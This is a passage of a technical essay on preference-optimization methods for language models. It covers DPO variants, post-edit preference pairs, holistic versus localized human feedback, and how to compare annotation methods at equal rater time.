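A simple way to counter displacement is to add −log π(y₊) to the loss, where y₊ is the winner. This term directly rewards the policy for making the winner more likely. It prevented the fall in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but filtering the data raised refusals more. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the winner becomes less likely than under the starting model. According to *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), its developers designed it for pairs with small edit distances.

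D'Oosterlinck and colleagues proposed choosing the direction according to the quality of the data. Let r₊ and r₋ be the implied DPO rewards of the winner and loser, which both start at zero. Their two losses are

APO-zero = −sigmoid(r₊) + sigmoid(r₋)

APO-down = sigmoid(r₊) − sigmoid(r₊ − r₋)

APO-zero makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. It suits winners that are better than the policy's usual outputs, and it gave CLAIR its best results. APO-down makes both less likely but lowers the loser more, which makes sense when the policy's outputs are already better than both.

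APO-down also worked best on CH-Wang and colleagues' edited pairs. This is surprising because the loss is designed to lower the probability of the corrected text. The policy had already been fine-tuned on the final versions, which may have made further increases unnecessary. Lowering the corrected text's probability is therefore not always harmful, and the effect depends on which outputs gain probability instead.

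Machine translation provides evidence from human edits. Translators often correct a machine's draft before publication, and the corrected version can naturally be treated as preferred to the draft. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, trained a language model on about 7,000 such pairs for English to German and 9,300 for English to Russian, although more than half of the Russian drafts had needed no correction.

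In the German experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected translations also made the faulty drafts more likely, even though the drafts weren't in the training data. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two versions instead of an ever-larger one, made both the drafts and the corrections less likely. The best results came from fine-tuning first and then training on the pairs with IPO plus a term that rewards the corrected version. On an automatic quality measure, this raised the German score from 95.6 with fine-tuning alone to 95.9, and the Russian score from 95.3 to 95.9. Training on the faulty drafts as well as the corrections therefore helped, but the improvement was small and no human judged the results.

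Another approach reduces the penalty on the good parts of a losing answer. Step-DPO does this for reasoning by finding the first wrong step and comparing a correct and an incorrect continuation from that point, so the correct beginning receives no penalty. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) estimates which tokens to penalize less without locating the error. It compares the gradient of each losing token with the gradients of winning answers, and shrinks the penalty more if penalizing the token would also make the winning behaviour less likely. Every penalty falls to between 27% and 73% of its usual size.

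Training a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with localized feedback on 209,000 pairs raised its average score on 11 benchmarks from 39.9 to 42.0, compared with 41.0 for DPO. The advantage was much larger when the policy could drift further from its starting point. In the most extreme setting, localized feedback reached 47.8, while ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance. Random or uniform weights with the same average did worse, so the benefit doesn't come only from weaker penalties.

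This result weakens the case for collecting localized feedback, because the method behind it only needs a human or AI to judge which whole answer is better. But the method can't replace raters' reasons. If the winning answer is both more accurate and longer, its gradient reinforces both qualities, even if the raters preferred it for only one of them.

### The case for holistic feedback at scale

Holistic labels are easy to collect in large numbers. A chat product can record a thumbs-up from a user who would never highlight ten spans and explain them. Holistic labels also don't require a list of faults designed in advance. The list that CH-Wang and colleagues used applies to answers about documents, and they expect tutoring, therapy or code to need new ones. A holistic choice can also reflect an omission, such as a missing warning about unhashable items, where there is no span to mark.

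Averaging over many ordinary pairs can replace some of the control that editing provides. In the earlier regression example, collecting 1.6 times as many ordinary pairs makes up for a correlation of 0.6 between two qualities. If each controlled pair costs twice as much as an ordinary one, ordinary pairs are cheaper overall. At a correlation of 0.9, the developer would need 5.3 times as many ordinary pairs, so controlled pairs are cheaper. This comparison assumes that the developer knows which qualities to measure and that raters judge both kinds of pair equally well. The second assumption may not hold, because narrowing a question can make it easier or harder to answer.

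Simple instructions can also work better than detailed ones with AI annotators. In the *AIR* experiments, policies averaged 43.5 on five benchmarks when the annotator gave each answer a single overall score, and 40.3 when it compared answers in pairs with detailed guidelines and explanations. But most of that gap came from comparing pairs instead of scoring answers separately. Replacing general guidelines with fine-grained ones lowered the average by only 0.9. He and colleagues suggest that the fine-grained guidelines, which an AI wrote for each task, narrowed what the annotator considered.

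This is consistent with the medical experiments in which checklists improved the reward, because the best of those checklists gave the judge information from a reference answer. A detailed checklist is less likely to help when it only splits into parts a judgement that the annotator can already make well.

A developer could also use holistic labels for most of the data and add controlled pairs for the few components that are too strongly correlated for averaging to separate quickly.

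### Comparing methods at equal rater time

Comparing methods by the number of pairs can be misleading, because one session of span marking yields many edited pairs and an ordinary session yields one. CH-Wang and colleagues measured 455 seconds for their full procedure on two answers and 419 seconds for a simple choice, so raters could make about 109 ordinary choices in the time needed for 100 full annotations. Having 9% more ordinary pairs would be unlikely to close a gap of 169 Elo points.

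The 9% figure probably won't apply to every task. In an average session, raters marked about 10 spans and ticked about 40 boxes, which would be hard to do in 36 extra seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that raters who only choose an answer already have to work out their reasons, so marking them adds little time. Reading also took most of the time because the answers were long and the questions difficult. With short answers, a simple choice might take 20 seconds, and marking spans could easily double or triple that.

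A fair test would give every method the same number of rater hours and include conditions that separate the possible causes of an improvement:

| What raters do | Training pairs | What the condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two sampled answers | The two answers | Baseline |
| Choose between an answer and the model's unguided rewrite | The answer and the rewrite | Rewriting without localized feedback |
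| Mark spans in an answer | The original and the full rewrite | Information from the marked spans |
| Mark spans in an answer | Successive single edits | Smaller differences |
| Mark spans, then compare the versions before and after each edit | Single edits with human labels | Confirmation that each edit helps |

Every condition would need the same starting model and an equally thorough search for a suitable loss, since using only DPO would favour the dissimilar pairs. The time spent designing a list of faults and training the raters should count towards the budget. New raters who don't know how the policies differ should judge complete answers, including answers to kinds of request that the training data didn't cover.

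The final evaluation would also have to be much larger. The 8-point lead of sampled stepwise edits over full rewrites corresponds to a win rate of 51.2%. Putting that rate two standard errors above 50% would take about 7,500 direct comparisons between the two policies. CH-Wang and colleagues had 263 human comparisons for seven models. A developer might reasonably decide that such a small difference doesn't matter and use whichever method is cheaper.

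The test should also cover several annotation budgets. Localized feedback did well with 277 pairs, when the policy had to learn a lot from each annotated answer. With 200,000 pairs, the policy may already have learned most of the same things through ordinary averaging, and only the correlations that are hard to average out would remain.

Model size could also change the result. The language-model policies in these experiments, including those from October 2026, had at most 8 billion parameters. A much stronger model might find and fix most faults without marked spans, which would make the raters' marks less valuable. The marks could instead become more valuable if such a model followed them more precisely and made fewer off-target changes. CH-Wang and colleagues leave open whether their method would improve frontier models.
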